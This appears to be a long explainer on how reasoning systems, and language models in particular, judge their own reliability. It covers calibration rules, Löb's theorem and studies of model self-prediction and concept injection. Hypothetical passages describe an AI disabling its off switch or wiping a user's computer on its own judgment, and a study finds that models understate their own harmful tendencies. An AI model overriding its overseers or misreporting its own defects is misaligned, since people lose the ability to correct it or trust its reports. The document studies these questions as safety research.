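Even then, the system may favour a candidate that hides the fault, but it won't always. Suppose a program diagnoses broken pumps and is 90% confident in every diagnosis. It makes 100 diagnoses, and 70 are right. The program logs the outcomes, but a bug deletes 22 of the 30 failures, so the log shows 70 successes in 78 cases, or about 90%. If the program now uses the log to judge whether its diagnoses are right 90% or 70% of the time, it will favour 90%. It could still catch the bug by comparing the 78 entries in the log with the 100 diagnoses it sent out.

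| Fault | Judgements it affects | What could still reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Short leg | None | Tilt readings |
| Slipped tilt sensor | Those that use the tilt sensor | A spirit level |
| Log that loses failures | Estimates of reliability based on the log | The number of diagnoses sent out |
| Reversed rule for learning from experience | All those based on experience | Someone outside the system |

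The reversed rule is the strongest example for the objection. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that something will work next time as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *s* is the number of successes in *n* attempts. A method that has failed nine times out of nine gets 1/11, or 9%. A mind with the reversed rule would count failures instead of successes and get 10/11, or 91%. After 99 failures it would be 99% sure of success. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines asking such minds why they keep using a rule that never works, and they give its past failures as the reason.

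Yudkowsky notes that natural selection would quickly have eliminated brains like this. Engineers would probably notice such a machine too, because it would fail at nearly everything. A milder fault, such as the bug in the log, could survive much longer.

### The flawed lens

In his essay *The Lens That Sees Its Flaws* (2007), Yudkowsky compares the brain to a flawed lens that can partly correct itself. A mouse can see, but it doesn't know that it has a visual cortex, so it can't correct for optical illusions. A person can learn how light, eyes and brain produce an image, work out where the process goes wrong, and allow for the error.

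Yudkowsky's example comes from an online chatroom, where he asked whether people expected a nuclear war in the next 20 years. One person expected none for 100 years and, when Yudkowsky asked why, answered "Pure hope." Hope would push the forecast in the same direction whether or not a war was coming, so it is not evidence about war. Someone who realises this can adjust the forecast while remaining just as hopeful.

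This correction works only if hope has not also distorted the person's understanding of evidence. A commenter on the essay similarly suggested that the lens may see only parts of itself, and only some of its flaws. Another replied that people, unlike mice, can come to see more of the lens. The essay claims only that correction makes the lens more powerful, which is compatible with both comments but doesn't guarantee that a person will notice a particular flaw.

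In his 2008 essay, Yudkowsky answers the charge that such reasoning is circular. He accepts that he can examine his brain only with his brain, but distinguishes this from having an assumption that he may not question. Suppose a sheet of paper states that everything on it is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. The sheet would support its claim equally well whatever the real mass was. An honest examination of one's own reasoning, by contrast, can reveal that the reasoning is faulty.

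A machine self-test that always prints "no faults found" is like the sheet of paper. One that multiplies two numbers and compares the result with a product engineers stored beforehand can report a fault, even though the processor under test also makes the comparison.

Yudkowsky adds that people who lose their religion notice problems by standards they already hold, for example that their prayers go unanswered, without first entering a neutral state of mind. He recommends changing any principle that fails one's own examination, then re-examining everything with the improved principles. This could go wrong if the starting point is bad enough, and he considers the worry that most randomly generated minds would settle into a consistent but false view. He answers that natural selection did not generate human minds at random. A machine would have to get an adequate starting point from its design,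 training and testing.

### Moving confidence to match the record

The lens argument doesn't determine how large a correction should be. *Second Guessing*, by the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush (2009), gives a rule for this. The rule is meant for people such as an eyewitness who is 95% sure she has identified a murderer and then learns that confident eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident.

Such a doubt is hard to state without contradiction. Suppose a woman is more than 99% confident in a claim and knows exactly how confident she is. She cannot consistently think there is also more than a 5% chance that she is this confident and wrong, because her confidence in the claim would then be below 95%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* points out the awkward consequence that if she can't coherently attribute unreliability to herself, evidence of her unreliability gives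 her no reason to change her mind.

Roush avoids this by keeping two probabilities apart. P(*q*) is a person's confidence in a claim *q*, and PR is an objective probability, such as the rate at which claims of this kind turn out to be true. Her reliability at confidence *x* is then

PR(*q* | P(*q*) = *x*) = *y*

A person's *calibration curve* gives her reliability, *y*, at each level of confidence, *x*. Roush's rule is that someone who finds that her confidence is *x*, and believes that her reliability at that level is *y*, should change her confidence to *y*.

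The argument for the rule has two steps. First, if a person's confidence in a claim is *x*, and claims she holds at *x* have an objective probability of *y*, then this claim's objective probability is also *y*. Second, by the *Principal Principle*, her confidence in a claim should equal what she takes its objective probability to be. Someone who stays at 90% while believing that the objective probability is 70% violates this principle but not the axioms of probability, so she can start from that state and update. Roush's solution requires at least slight uncertainty about one's own confidence or reliability. Roush defends this requirement by arguing that what a person believes is an empirical matter, like the number of people with swine flu, so rationality does not demand perfect knowledge of it.

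Suppose the pump program gets a new record, this time without the bug, and its confidence now varies:

| Stated confidence | Diagnoses | Correct | Confidence after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 30% | 100 | 45 | 45% |

The rule raises confidence as well as lowering it, and this can change what the program does. If replacing the right part saves $100 and replacing the wrong one costs $300, acting on a diagnosis that is 90% likely to be right saves $60 on average. At 70%, it loses $20 on average, so the program should order another test first.

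None of this makes the program better at diagnosis. Its confidence in all 200 diagnoses in the top row moves to 70%, and it still can't separate the 60 wrong ones from the rest. The encyclopedia describes two people, Anton and Ana, who draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence and then learn that people in their condition are right 60% of the time. If both adjust their confidence to 60%, Ana, who reasoned badly, is less confident but still favours the wrong answer. Good calibration can even be useless. A forecaster who gives the yearly frequency of rain as each day's chance of rain will be well calibrated, but the forecast won't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

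Often a system has only a rough idea of its reliability. A pilot calculates that she has enough fuel for an extra fifty miles, then notices that she is at 10,500 feet, where a shortage of oxygen can impair judgement without the person noticing. For such cases, Roush (2017), in *Bayesian Re-Calibration*, takes a weighted average:

new confidence = P(reliable) × *x* + P(unreliable) × (chance of being right if unreliable)

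Suppose the pilot was 95% sure of her calculation, half of all people at this altitude are affected, and an affected person's calculation is right half the time. Her new confidence is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5, or about 73%. If she clips an oxygen meter to her finger and a normal reading makes her 98% sure she is unaffected, her confidence returns to 94%. The meter helps because it works the same way even when her brain is short of oxygen.

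### Who calibrates the calibration?

Once the pump program has lowered its confidence from 90% to 70%, someone could ask how reliable it is at 70%, and then how reliable the next correction is. Roush takes this regress seriously because chronic self-doubters seem to be caught in it. She answers that each round concerns a different set of cases. The second round covers diagnoses that began at 90% and that the program then lowered to 70%, so its record on diagnoses that began at 70% is irrelevant.

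Those are the same 200 diagnoses in the old record, and 140 of them are still correct, so applying the rule again gives 70% and changes nothing. Only new evidence could justify another correction. Suppose the program makes 20 more diagnoses of this kind and 12 are right. That is only 60%, but a program with a true rate of 70% would get 12 or fewer right about 23% of the time, so there is little reason to make another correction. Roush expects usable evidence to run out quickly, perhaps after the first correction, and the doubter should stop then.

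This ends the regress, but it doesn't guarantee that the program reaches the right confidence level. Its record may come from old pumps when its next job is a new model. The scoring may also be wrong. The encyclopedia describes a doctor who has evidence that he is unreliable. He checks his past decisions by how confident he feels about them and concludes that his record is excellent. If the pump program scored itself this way, all 200 diagnoses would count as correct, and Roush's rule would raise its confidence from 90% to 100%.

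An outside marker can make some mistakes and still be useful, but its mistakes do the most damage when they coincide with those of the program it is marking. Suppose a program gets 70 of 100 diagnoses right, and a mechanic marks them with random errors in 5% of cases. The measured accuracy will be about 68%, which is close enough. If the marker is instead a second program, trained on the same data, that accepts every correct diagnosis but also 20 of the 30 wrong ones, the measured accuracy will be 90%, and the first program's overconfidence will go unnoticed.

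An outside score can also measure the wrong thing. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that the benchmark scores of self-rewriting coding agents did not match the agents' potential for further improvement.

### Simulating one's own mistakes

A new system has no track record, and some track records are too dangerous to collect. For example, it would be unsafe to let an AI disable its off switch just to learn how often it is right to do so. AI safety researchers have discussed having the system generate its track record by simulation instead, which they call taking the *outside view* of itself. The aim is *corrigibility*, meaning that an AI lets people correct it.

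Suppose an AI assistant becomes 99% sure that its boss wants it to wipe her computer. Before acting, it does the following:

1. It generates many imaginary bosses, each with known preferences and a known tendency to make certain mistakes.
2. It runs a copy of its own learning algorithm on each boss, without giving the copy the preferences.
3. It selects the runs in which the copy concludes that the boss wants the computer wiped.
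4. It uses the known preferences to count how often that conclusion is correct.
5. If the conclusion is usually wrong, it leaves the computer alone and asks.

With 10,000 imaginary bosses, the copy might reach this conclusion 400 times and be right in only 20 of those cases, or 5%. The assistant would then distrust its own 99% confidence. If the copy were right in 396 of the 400 cases, or 99%, the assistant could go ahead. It would therefore defer to people where its algorithm tends to fail and overrule them only where it knows better.

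The copy leaves out the outside-view check because otherwise it would have to simulate itself simulating itself without end. This also avoids the diagonal argument, in which a machine reacts to a forecast of its own output. The proposal mentions allowing a fixed number of nested simulations instead, but leaves open whether the answers would converge as that number grows.

One critic objected that the imaginary bosses come from the agent's own model of people. Suppose that model is misspecified and assumes that people care only about the state the world ends up in. A keen gardener who enjoys gardening would be unhappy if a machine gave her a finished garden and kept it that way forever. But every simulated gardener would be delighted, because the agent built them all on its own assumption, so the algorithm would get a perfect score. The critic thought the method could still expose problems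 in an agent that learns from a reward signal and uses a separate model of people for the test, since the reward signal and the model need not share a fault.

The proposer agreed, and was pessimistic about simple implementations for this reason. The proposal already included two other difficulties. The agent must decide which simulated situations are similar enough to the real one, and a person's behaviour can fit many different combinations of preferences and mistakes. The proposer was describing how a corrigible agent tends to reason, which is a more modest aim than designing one.

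The same critic also doubted that an agent needs to distrust itself, because an agent unsure what is right can average over the possibilities and take the action with the highest expected value. The proposer agreed that this works for an ideal reasoner with the right goal, but replied that a biased reasoner generally has to assess how well its algorithm performs in a given situation.

A numerical example supports the proposer. Suppose wiping the computer gains 10 points if the boss wants it and loses 500 if she doesn't. If the assistant is 99% confident that she wants it, the average is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 4.9, so it wipes the computer. At 5% confidence, the average is −474.5. Averaging gives the right answer only if the probabilities are sound, and here the faulty algorithm produced the 99%. An ideal reasoner would not have arrived at that number.

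The outside view may also not help an agent with the wrong goal. An assistant that doesn't care what its boss wants has no reason to act on the 5%. The proposer hoped the method could increase corrigibility without assuming the agent has a good goal, but admitted to being confused about how.

### What Löb's theorem rules out

Some theoretical agents need a stricter kind of self-trust because they act only on what they can prove. To rely on its future proofs without checking each one, such an agent would have to prove that everything it can prove is true. Martin Löb's 1955 theorem rules this out.

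Löb's theorem applies to consistent systems that can express ordinary arithmetic. In the theorem, □P means "P is provable in this system". If such a system can prove □P → P, or "if P is provable, then P is true", it can already prove P. The proof uses a self-referential sentence L, which states "if L is provable, then P".

1. Suppose the system has proved □P → P.
2. It can also prove □L → □P. If L has a proof, the system can prove both L and the fact that L is provable, and together these give P.
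3. Combining these two results gives □L → P.
4. That is exactly what L states, so the system has proved L.
5. Since it has proved L, it can prove □L, and the result in line 3 then gives P.

Now let P be "0 = 1". Proving "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" would amount to proving that the system is consistent, meaning that it never proves 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, a system that proved this would also prove 0 = 1. So a consistent system can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

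Suppose a robot opens a valve only when it can prove that doing so is safe, and it wants to build a successor with the same axioms and the same rule. It would like to prove in advance that any valve the successor proves safe really is safe. But it can prove this about a particular valve only if it can already prove that valve safe, so it can't leave the proof to the successor. LessWrong's *tiling agents*, an entry on agents that create similar or better versions of themselves, calls this the *Löbian obstacle*. The same obstacle stops the robot from trusting itself. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, stresses that the obstacle remains even if the robot knows that the successor reasons correctly within their shared system.

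*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the problem extends beyond arithmetic. Several standard logics of knowledge and belief, on which most models of agents in game theory and computer science rely, become inconsistent when agents can form self-referring sentences. The paper offers two weaker logics that avoid this.

A designer could give the robot an extra axiom stating that the successor's system is sound. The robot can then trust the successor, but the successor lacks the extra axiom and can't trust a successor of its own in the same way. With ten such axioms, each stating that the system below it is sound, the trust would last for ten generations.

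Trusting successors without any reason is no better. *Embedded Agency* describes the *procrastination paradox*, in which an agent puts off a task forever because it always trusts its future self to do it. Weaver instead suggests changing the conditions under which an agent may act, and adds a notion of "assertibility" to arithmetic. *Working through a small tiling result* tentatively attributes the obstacle to the requirement that one proof of fixed length justify trust in all future proofs, however long, and looks for a form of trust without this requirement.

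### Trust without proof

Löb's theorem still allows a system to find its own errors, check a particular proof line by line, or estimate how often it is right. If an outside checker examines 10,000 of a program's proofs and finds mistakes in 10, the program can reasonably be 99.9% confident in its next proof. This applies Roush's rule to mathematics and doesn't require a proof that the system is sound.

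*Embedded Agency* explains that no computable assignment of probabilities can agree with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. If an agent starts with such an assignment and updates on each theorem it proves, its beliefs may swing back and forth without settling. *Logical induction*, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, requires only that nobody can reliably win bets against the agent using strategies that are quick to compute. *Abram Demski*, a research mentor's profile from MATS, describes current work on when one reasoner of this kind should trust another, where one represents human scientific progress and the other represents the progress of AI.

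Theorists are also studying how much an imperfect self-assessment matters. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* examines a theorem about when an agent has no reason to modify itself. The original theorem assumes that the agent can count on its future self to choose the best action. The note shows that if this expectation is off by some amount, the result is off by the same amount, though the error has to shrink towards zero as the agent learns.

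Small errors can still accumulate over many steps. If an agent that rewrites itself has a 99.9% chance of getting each rewrite right, and the errors are independent, its chance of getting 1,000 in a row right is only about 37%.

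## Testing whether a language model can predict itself

A system that corrects its confidence by Roush's rule needs a record of how often it is right. Researchers can collect a similar record of how well a language model predicts its own behaviour. They ask the model what it would do in some situation, put it in that situation, and compare its prediction with what it does.

A model can predict its own behaviour accurately without having inside information about itself. Suppose a model forecasts, for each of 100 questions, whether it would abandon a correct answer if a user objected, and 80 of its forecasts are right. If the model actually abandons its answer on 80 of the questions, predicting "abandons" every time would do equally well. A second model that had studied the first one's past answers might do even better. Researchers therefore compare the model with an *observer*, a different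 model that has the same evidence about the first model's behaviour. If the model predicts its own behaviour more accurately than the observer does, that is evidence that it has inside information, which is called privileged access.

### Training a model and its observer

In an early version of the test, Kadavath and colleagues had models predict, before answering a factual question, whether they would answer it correctly (*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, 2022). The researchers also checked whether a model predicted its own knowledge better than another model did. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) describes the outcome as mixed but generally positive for models at the level of GPT-3.

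Binder and colleagues extended the test to other behaviour. They typically gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "Early in 1931, the", and asked what the second character of its continuation would be. They asked about a property of the continuation because a model asked for the continuation itself could ignore the question and just continue the sentence. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

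Untrained models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of prompts not included in the training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. They also trained observers on the same number of examples of the same model's behaviour.

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the observer |
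|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

Llama predicted its own behavior better than GPT-4o predicted it, even though GPT-4o is the more capable model, so general ability alone does not explain the result. More data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The older GPT-3.5 predicted itself only 0.8 percentage points more accurately than its observers did.

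The trained models could also predict, to some extent, how likely their answers were. If a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should give a 70% chance that the second letter of its answer will be "a". The training examples contained only the most likely answer, not the percentages. Yet in a test with lists of animals, self-prediction training cut Llama's average error in such percentages from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, while cross-training reduced it only to 21.3.

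After GPT-4o had learned to predict itself, Binder and colleagues changed its behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about what GPT-4o would do, and it also changed GPT-4o's answers to other prompts. On those prompts, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself would have kept predicting its old behaviour. However, most of the predictions were still wrong, and the test did not compare them with an outside observer's. Binder and colleagues argue that an outsider would be unlikely to guess how the change would spread to new prompts. This is plausible, but they did not measure it.

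The ability was limited. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the length of a response, the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of a story's main character. They also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether a user's "Are you sure?" would make them change an answer. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

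In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model can predict how an edit to its prompt would affect its behaviour. In one case, the model Gemma misstated the range of a function with parameters named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the error in 1 of 30. Training on such experiments helped models predict the effects of edits in new settings, but models trained on another model's experiments did as well as those trained on their own. Karvonen and colleagues note that another group found the opposite.

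### Does the model just run itself?

Binder and colleagues suggest a mechanism they call *self-simulation*. A model asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" might internally produce "Fuji", then read off the "u". This would explain why the models succeeded with short answers and failed with long ones, because a model that has to reply immediately cannot work out a whole film review in the computation that produces one word.

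Singh and colleagues point out that self-simulation would give a model privileged access but not introspection in the strong sense. It would also help little with diagnosis. Suppose a model wrongly believes that the capital of Australia is Sydney. It could simulate itself and correctly predict that the second letter of its answer would be "y", but the simulation would not indicate that the answer was wrong.

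### Observers that are nearly identical

GPT-4o and Llama differ in their design and training data, which may make it hard for either to predict the other. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore included near-copies of the model as observers, such as versions trained from different random starting points. They tested 21 openly available models without giving them special training.

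Their first experiment was about grammar. A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, so researchers can measure its preference between two sentences directly:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

If sentence 1 is "The keys are here" and sentence 2 is "The keys is here", a positive number means the model favours the correct one. The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better and measured how strongly its reply favoured one over the other. If a model has access to its own probabilities, its replies should track them more closely than they track a near-copy's probabilities.

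The correlation between a model's replies and its own probabilities was never above 0.25, and the correlation with a near-copy's probabilities was about as high. After the researchers accounted for how similar two models' probabilities were, a model's replies were no more correlated with its own probabilities than with another model's. A second experiment, on which of two words should come next, had the same result. It included nonsense sentences and random strings of words, which have no right answer that all good models would agree on.

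This conflicts less with Binder and colleagues' findings than the titles suggest, because their models also predicted themselves poorly before training. It is unclear how much of their lead after training, about 13 to 17 points in the table above, would remain against a near-identical observer.

### Reports of temperature

Comşa and Shanahan's main example of "lightweight" introspection was a model that used a sentence it had just written to judge whether its sampling temperature was high or low. Song and colleagues, in their reply on privileged access, repeated this test with four newer models and varied the kind of sentence requested. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when told to write a "crazy" sentence and a low one when told to write a "factual" sentence, regardless of the real setting.

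Song and colleagues then showed the sentences to other models, which judged the temperature as accurately as the model that had written them. None of the models did better than chance, which shows that the model that wrote the sentences had no useful information about its own setting.

Their criterion limits how much computation the outsider can use. A model would therefore pass, even with imperfect reports, if it could read its temperature from an internal setting that an outsider could find only with a lot of computation.

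The criterion is harder to apply to self-simulation because the result depends on which models the outsider can use. An outsider who can run the same model on the original prompt will get the right answer with about the same amount of computation, so self-simulation fails. It passes if the outsider can use only other models. Song and colleagues seem to intend the second comparison, since they cite Binder and colleagues' result as evidence of privileged access in larger, specially trained models.

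### Four kinds of self-prediction

*Me, Myself, and π* introduced Introspect-Bench, a set of 796 test items that requires no special training. It has four tasks:

- The model predicts a particular word of its answer, such as the third.
- It predicts which side of an ethical dilemma it would favour after reasoning step by step.
- It reads one of its own answers and identifies which of several similarly worded questions produced it.
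- It writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model has to guess the word.

On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (*p* = 0.021). But the other models had not trained on the behaviour of the target, the model being predicted, so they were weaker observers than those in Binder and colleagues' study. A model asked to predict the third word of another model's answer may simply work out its own answer and give the third word of that. The result is therefore consistent with self-simulation, but it doesn't show how much training the observers on the target's behaviour would narrow the gap.

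Models that did well on one task did not reliably do well on the others. Llama 3.3 70B scored highest at predicting words (60.4%) and dilemmas (70.3%), but scored only 42.2% at identifying the question, where Grok 4.1 Fast led with 60.7%. Every model scored above 90% with the clues, so that task hardly distinguishes between them. If models had a single general faculty of self-knowledge, their scores across tasks should correlate more strongly.

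Surprisingly, when GPT-5.2 was asked to predict what it would conclude about a dilemma after long reasoning, its prediction matched that conclusion better than its immediate answer did. *Me, Myself, and π* takes this as proof that the model has access to its long-term behaviour. Another possible explanation, which requires no self-knowledge, is that the instruction to predict a more careful future self leads the model to consider the dilemma more carefully. The paper's analysis of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, found that this instruction spread the model's attention more widely over the text, and the paper conjectures that this produces a broader analysis of the dilemma.

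### Acting on confidence

Models are trained on a great deal of human writing about self-knowledge, so their statements about themselves may be imitation. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) instead studied what models do, using a method borrowed from research on animals.

In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a difficult question or passes it to a teammate, and tries to get the team as many correct answers as possible. A model with a usable sense of its own confidence should pass its teammate the questions it would get wrong. After controlling for visible signs of difficulty, such as the question's length and topic, Ackerman found a correlation of at most 0.3 between a model's decision to answer and its correctness on an earlier test. When Ackerman instead measured uncertainty by how widely a model spread its probabilities over the possible answers, the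 correlation reached almost 0.5 for the best model. Newer models generally did better.

Even so, most models gained little from this ability. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a team score higher than both its own and its teammate's, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Many models followed misleading cues. Several were more likely to pass on questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at these.

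The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate the answer itself. The model sees a question it has answered before, but not the answer it gave. It learns that the answer was wrong and has to choose a different one, so it must work out what it would have said. Any change in wording alters some answers, so Ackerman also ran a neutral version in which the model learned only that its response had been lost. The score is

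(changes when told it was wrong − changes in the neutral version) / (100% − changes in the neutral version)

If a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 60% when told they were wrong, it scores 40/80, or 0.5. The best models scored about 0.5. A model choosing at random among four options would change its answer 75% of the time, and every model changed its answers less often.

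However, the models' new answers were right more often than random choices would be, and were often the option they had previously ranked second. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both sets of multiple-choice questions that Ackerman could not explain by random choice, a preference for implausible options or added noise. These results suggest a weak ability to anticipate answers.

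### Measuring confidence

Ackerman controlled for signs of difficulty but did not compare the models with an observer. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, made that comparison for confidence. They asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, then looked at cases where one model answered yes and another no. If confidence reflects a model's own abilities, the model that answered yes should answer correctly more often.

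It hardly ever did. The average score for general-knowledge questions was 0.037, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one, and the relation disappeared between models of equal ability. The models largely judged the same factual questions to be hard and differed mainly in how readily they answered yes.

The average of all the models' judgements usually predicted a model's success better than that model's own judgement did. For example, Moran and Whiting asked GPT-4o 20 times whether it could solve each of a set of mathematics problems. They calculated how often a problem it solved had received more yeses than one it failed, counting ties as half. GPT-4o's own judgements scored 0.63, where chance is 0.5, and the average of all the models' judgements scored 0.74.

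In mathematics, contrary to the general pattern, differences in confidence did predict success. But Moran and Whiting found that reasoning models often solved the problem when asked whether they could, then reported how the attempt had gone. Confidence based on an attempt is useful, but it doesn't show that the model knew its abilities beforehand.

Measures of confidence can also mix up how confident a model is overall, how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and how easy the task is. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that language models are largely overconfident. An overconfident model can still separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, for example by assigning 99% confidence to every right answer and 90% to every wrong one. The separation also tends to look better when the task is easier for the model.

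Psychologists developed *meta-d′* to deal with these problems. Suppose a model has to classify statements as true or false. In signal detection theory, the evidence for true and false statements forms two overlapping bell curves, and *d′* is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. A model with a *d′* of 2 and no bias towards either answer is right about 84% of the time. Meta-*d′* is the *d′* that an ideal judge would need to produce confidence ratings that separate right from wrong answers as well as the model's ratings do. Their ratio is

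M-ratio = meta-*d′* / *d′*

If the model's meta-*d′* is 1, its M-ratio is 0.5, which means that its confidence reflects only part of the information available for its answers. A ratio of 1 means that its confidence reflects all of that information. According to *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026), a ratio above 1 means that confidence carries more information than expected.

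*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends meta-*d′* whenever possible, but acknowledges recent evidence that the M-ratio is not fully independent of ability and bias. The measure also requires a choice between two alternatives. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) explains that applying it to open-ended questions forces the ratio close to 1 whatever the model does. An earlier version of that paper made this mistake. Even a valid M-ratio of 1 does not establish privileged access, because the model may judge difficulty from cues that any observer could use.

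### Predicting habits

Because defects last, a useful self-diagnosis has to describe what a model tends to do across many situations. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested 12 model configurations on nine sets of such situations. In one set, a user disputed the model's correct answers in different school and university subjects, and the model had to predict how often it would abandon those answers in each subject. The table shows how closely different forecasts matched a model's actual behaviour, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

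| Basis of the forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| The average of other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
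| The average of other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models' answers reflected how AI systems generally behave. Averaging over several models removes some random error, which may explain part of the lead in the last two rows, but the question about AI agents in general involved no such averaging. A model's forecasts also correlated almost as strongly with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with its own (0.27). The larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were not detectably better at describing themselves.

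Blandfort and Pawar found one small sign of individual knowledge. After they accounted for other models' behaviour, a model's forecasts based on the exact questions still correlated with its own behaviour at 0.12. They caution that this could come from a better reading of the questions.

When asked how often "you" would behave harmfully, models gave estimates about 15 percentage points lower than when asked about AI agents in general. Developers who rely on such answers to find defects will therefore tend to underestimate those defects.

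Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models became better at the kind of forecast they had practised, but the training also changed their behaviour, so their forecasts partly described how they had behaved before it.

They suggest that training worked better for Binder and colleagues because a model computes its answer to a single prompt in one go, so training can teach it to report a property of that answer. But it never computes the rate at which it gives way to users across hundreds of conversations, so it has no such number to report.

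### A checklist for new studies

Four questions help to judge whether a study of this kind has found privileged access:

1. Did the model beat a well-informed observer? The observer should have the same evidence about the model's behaviour and, ideally, be nearly identical to it.
2. Could cues in the input solve the task? Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers which saw only the input could match models on some tests of access to internal states. It helps to use questions on which similar models behave differently.
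3. Did the forecasts follow a change in behaviour? Researchers should alter the model after its self-prediction training and measure its behaviour again, since the old record may no longer apply.
4. Did the model answer without a visible trial run? If it first wrote out a solution, an observer could have read the same text.

Of the positive results, Binder and colleagues' comes closest to passing, though only for short answers and without a near-identical observer.

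## Testing whether a language model can read its own internal states

A model can predict its own answers without reading its own activations, because it can work out each answer and report it. Testing whether a model can report an internal state is harder, because the researcher has to know what the state is, and the numbers inside a network aren't labeled. *Concept injection* avoids this problem. The researcher adds a vector that stands for a known concept to the model's activations, then asks whether the model notices.

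### Injecting a concept

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, introduced the method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers for every word or piece of a word. An experiment with the concept "bread" has four steps:

1. The researcher asks the model "Tell me about bread" and records its activations at one layer just before it answers.
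2. He does the same for many other words and subtracts their average. The remainder is the concept vector for bread.
3. In a new conversation, he tells the model that he can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so in half of the trials. He asks whether it detects one and what it is about.
4. In an injection trial, he adds the vector at that layer while the model reads the question and answers. In a control trial, he changes nothing.

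The injection is a simple addition:

new activations = old activations + strength × concept vector

The prompt is the same in both kinds of trial, so someone who read only the prompt could not tell them apart.

Injecting a vector for bread into a model makes it more likely to say "bread". If asked what it is thinking about, the model could begin "I am thinking about", continue with "bread" because of the vector, and answer correctly without detecting the injection. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly.

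Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the Claude models tested, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. They reported no injections in 100 control trials, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Weak injections usually went unreported, and very strong ones made the model ramble about the concept. Sometimes the concept affected a reply that denied any injection. After an injection of "ocean", one reply was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

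Even a successful report may be partly invented. Opus 4.1 described an injected thought about loudness as "overly intense". The experiment can confirm the injection and its topic, but not that anything in the model corresponds to the intensity.

### Recognising planted words

Lindsey also tested whether models check their output against what they were about to say. The model read a sentence and had to name the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". He then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. Models usually replied that it was an accident.

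If he injected the vector for "bread" while Opus 4.1 was reading the original sentence, the model more often accepted the planted word as its own and made up a reason for choosing it. Injecting an unrelated concept had less effect, and injecting "bread" after the planted word did not work. This suggests that the model uses activations left over from before the answer, in addition to rereading the conversation and judging whether "bread" fits.

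A model performs this self-check without being asked to, and it could help the model detect when a user has inserted words into its output. But the check is no more reliable than the earlier activations it depends on, just as the pump-diagnosis program's estimate of its own reliability was no more accurate than its log. Someone who alters both the answer and the activations can make the model treat an inserted word as its own.

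The planted-word test worked best with injections slightly more than halfway through the network, while detecting injected thoughts worked best about two-thirds of the way through. Lindsey concludes that the two abilities probably use different mechanisms.

### More than a habit of saying yes

An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often. However, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, found that injections pushed small open models towards yes even on unrelated questions such as "Is the Moon made of green cheese?"

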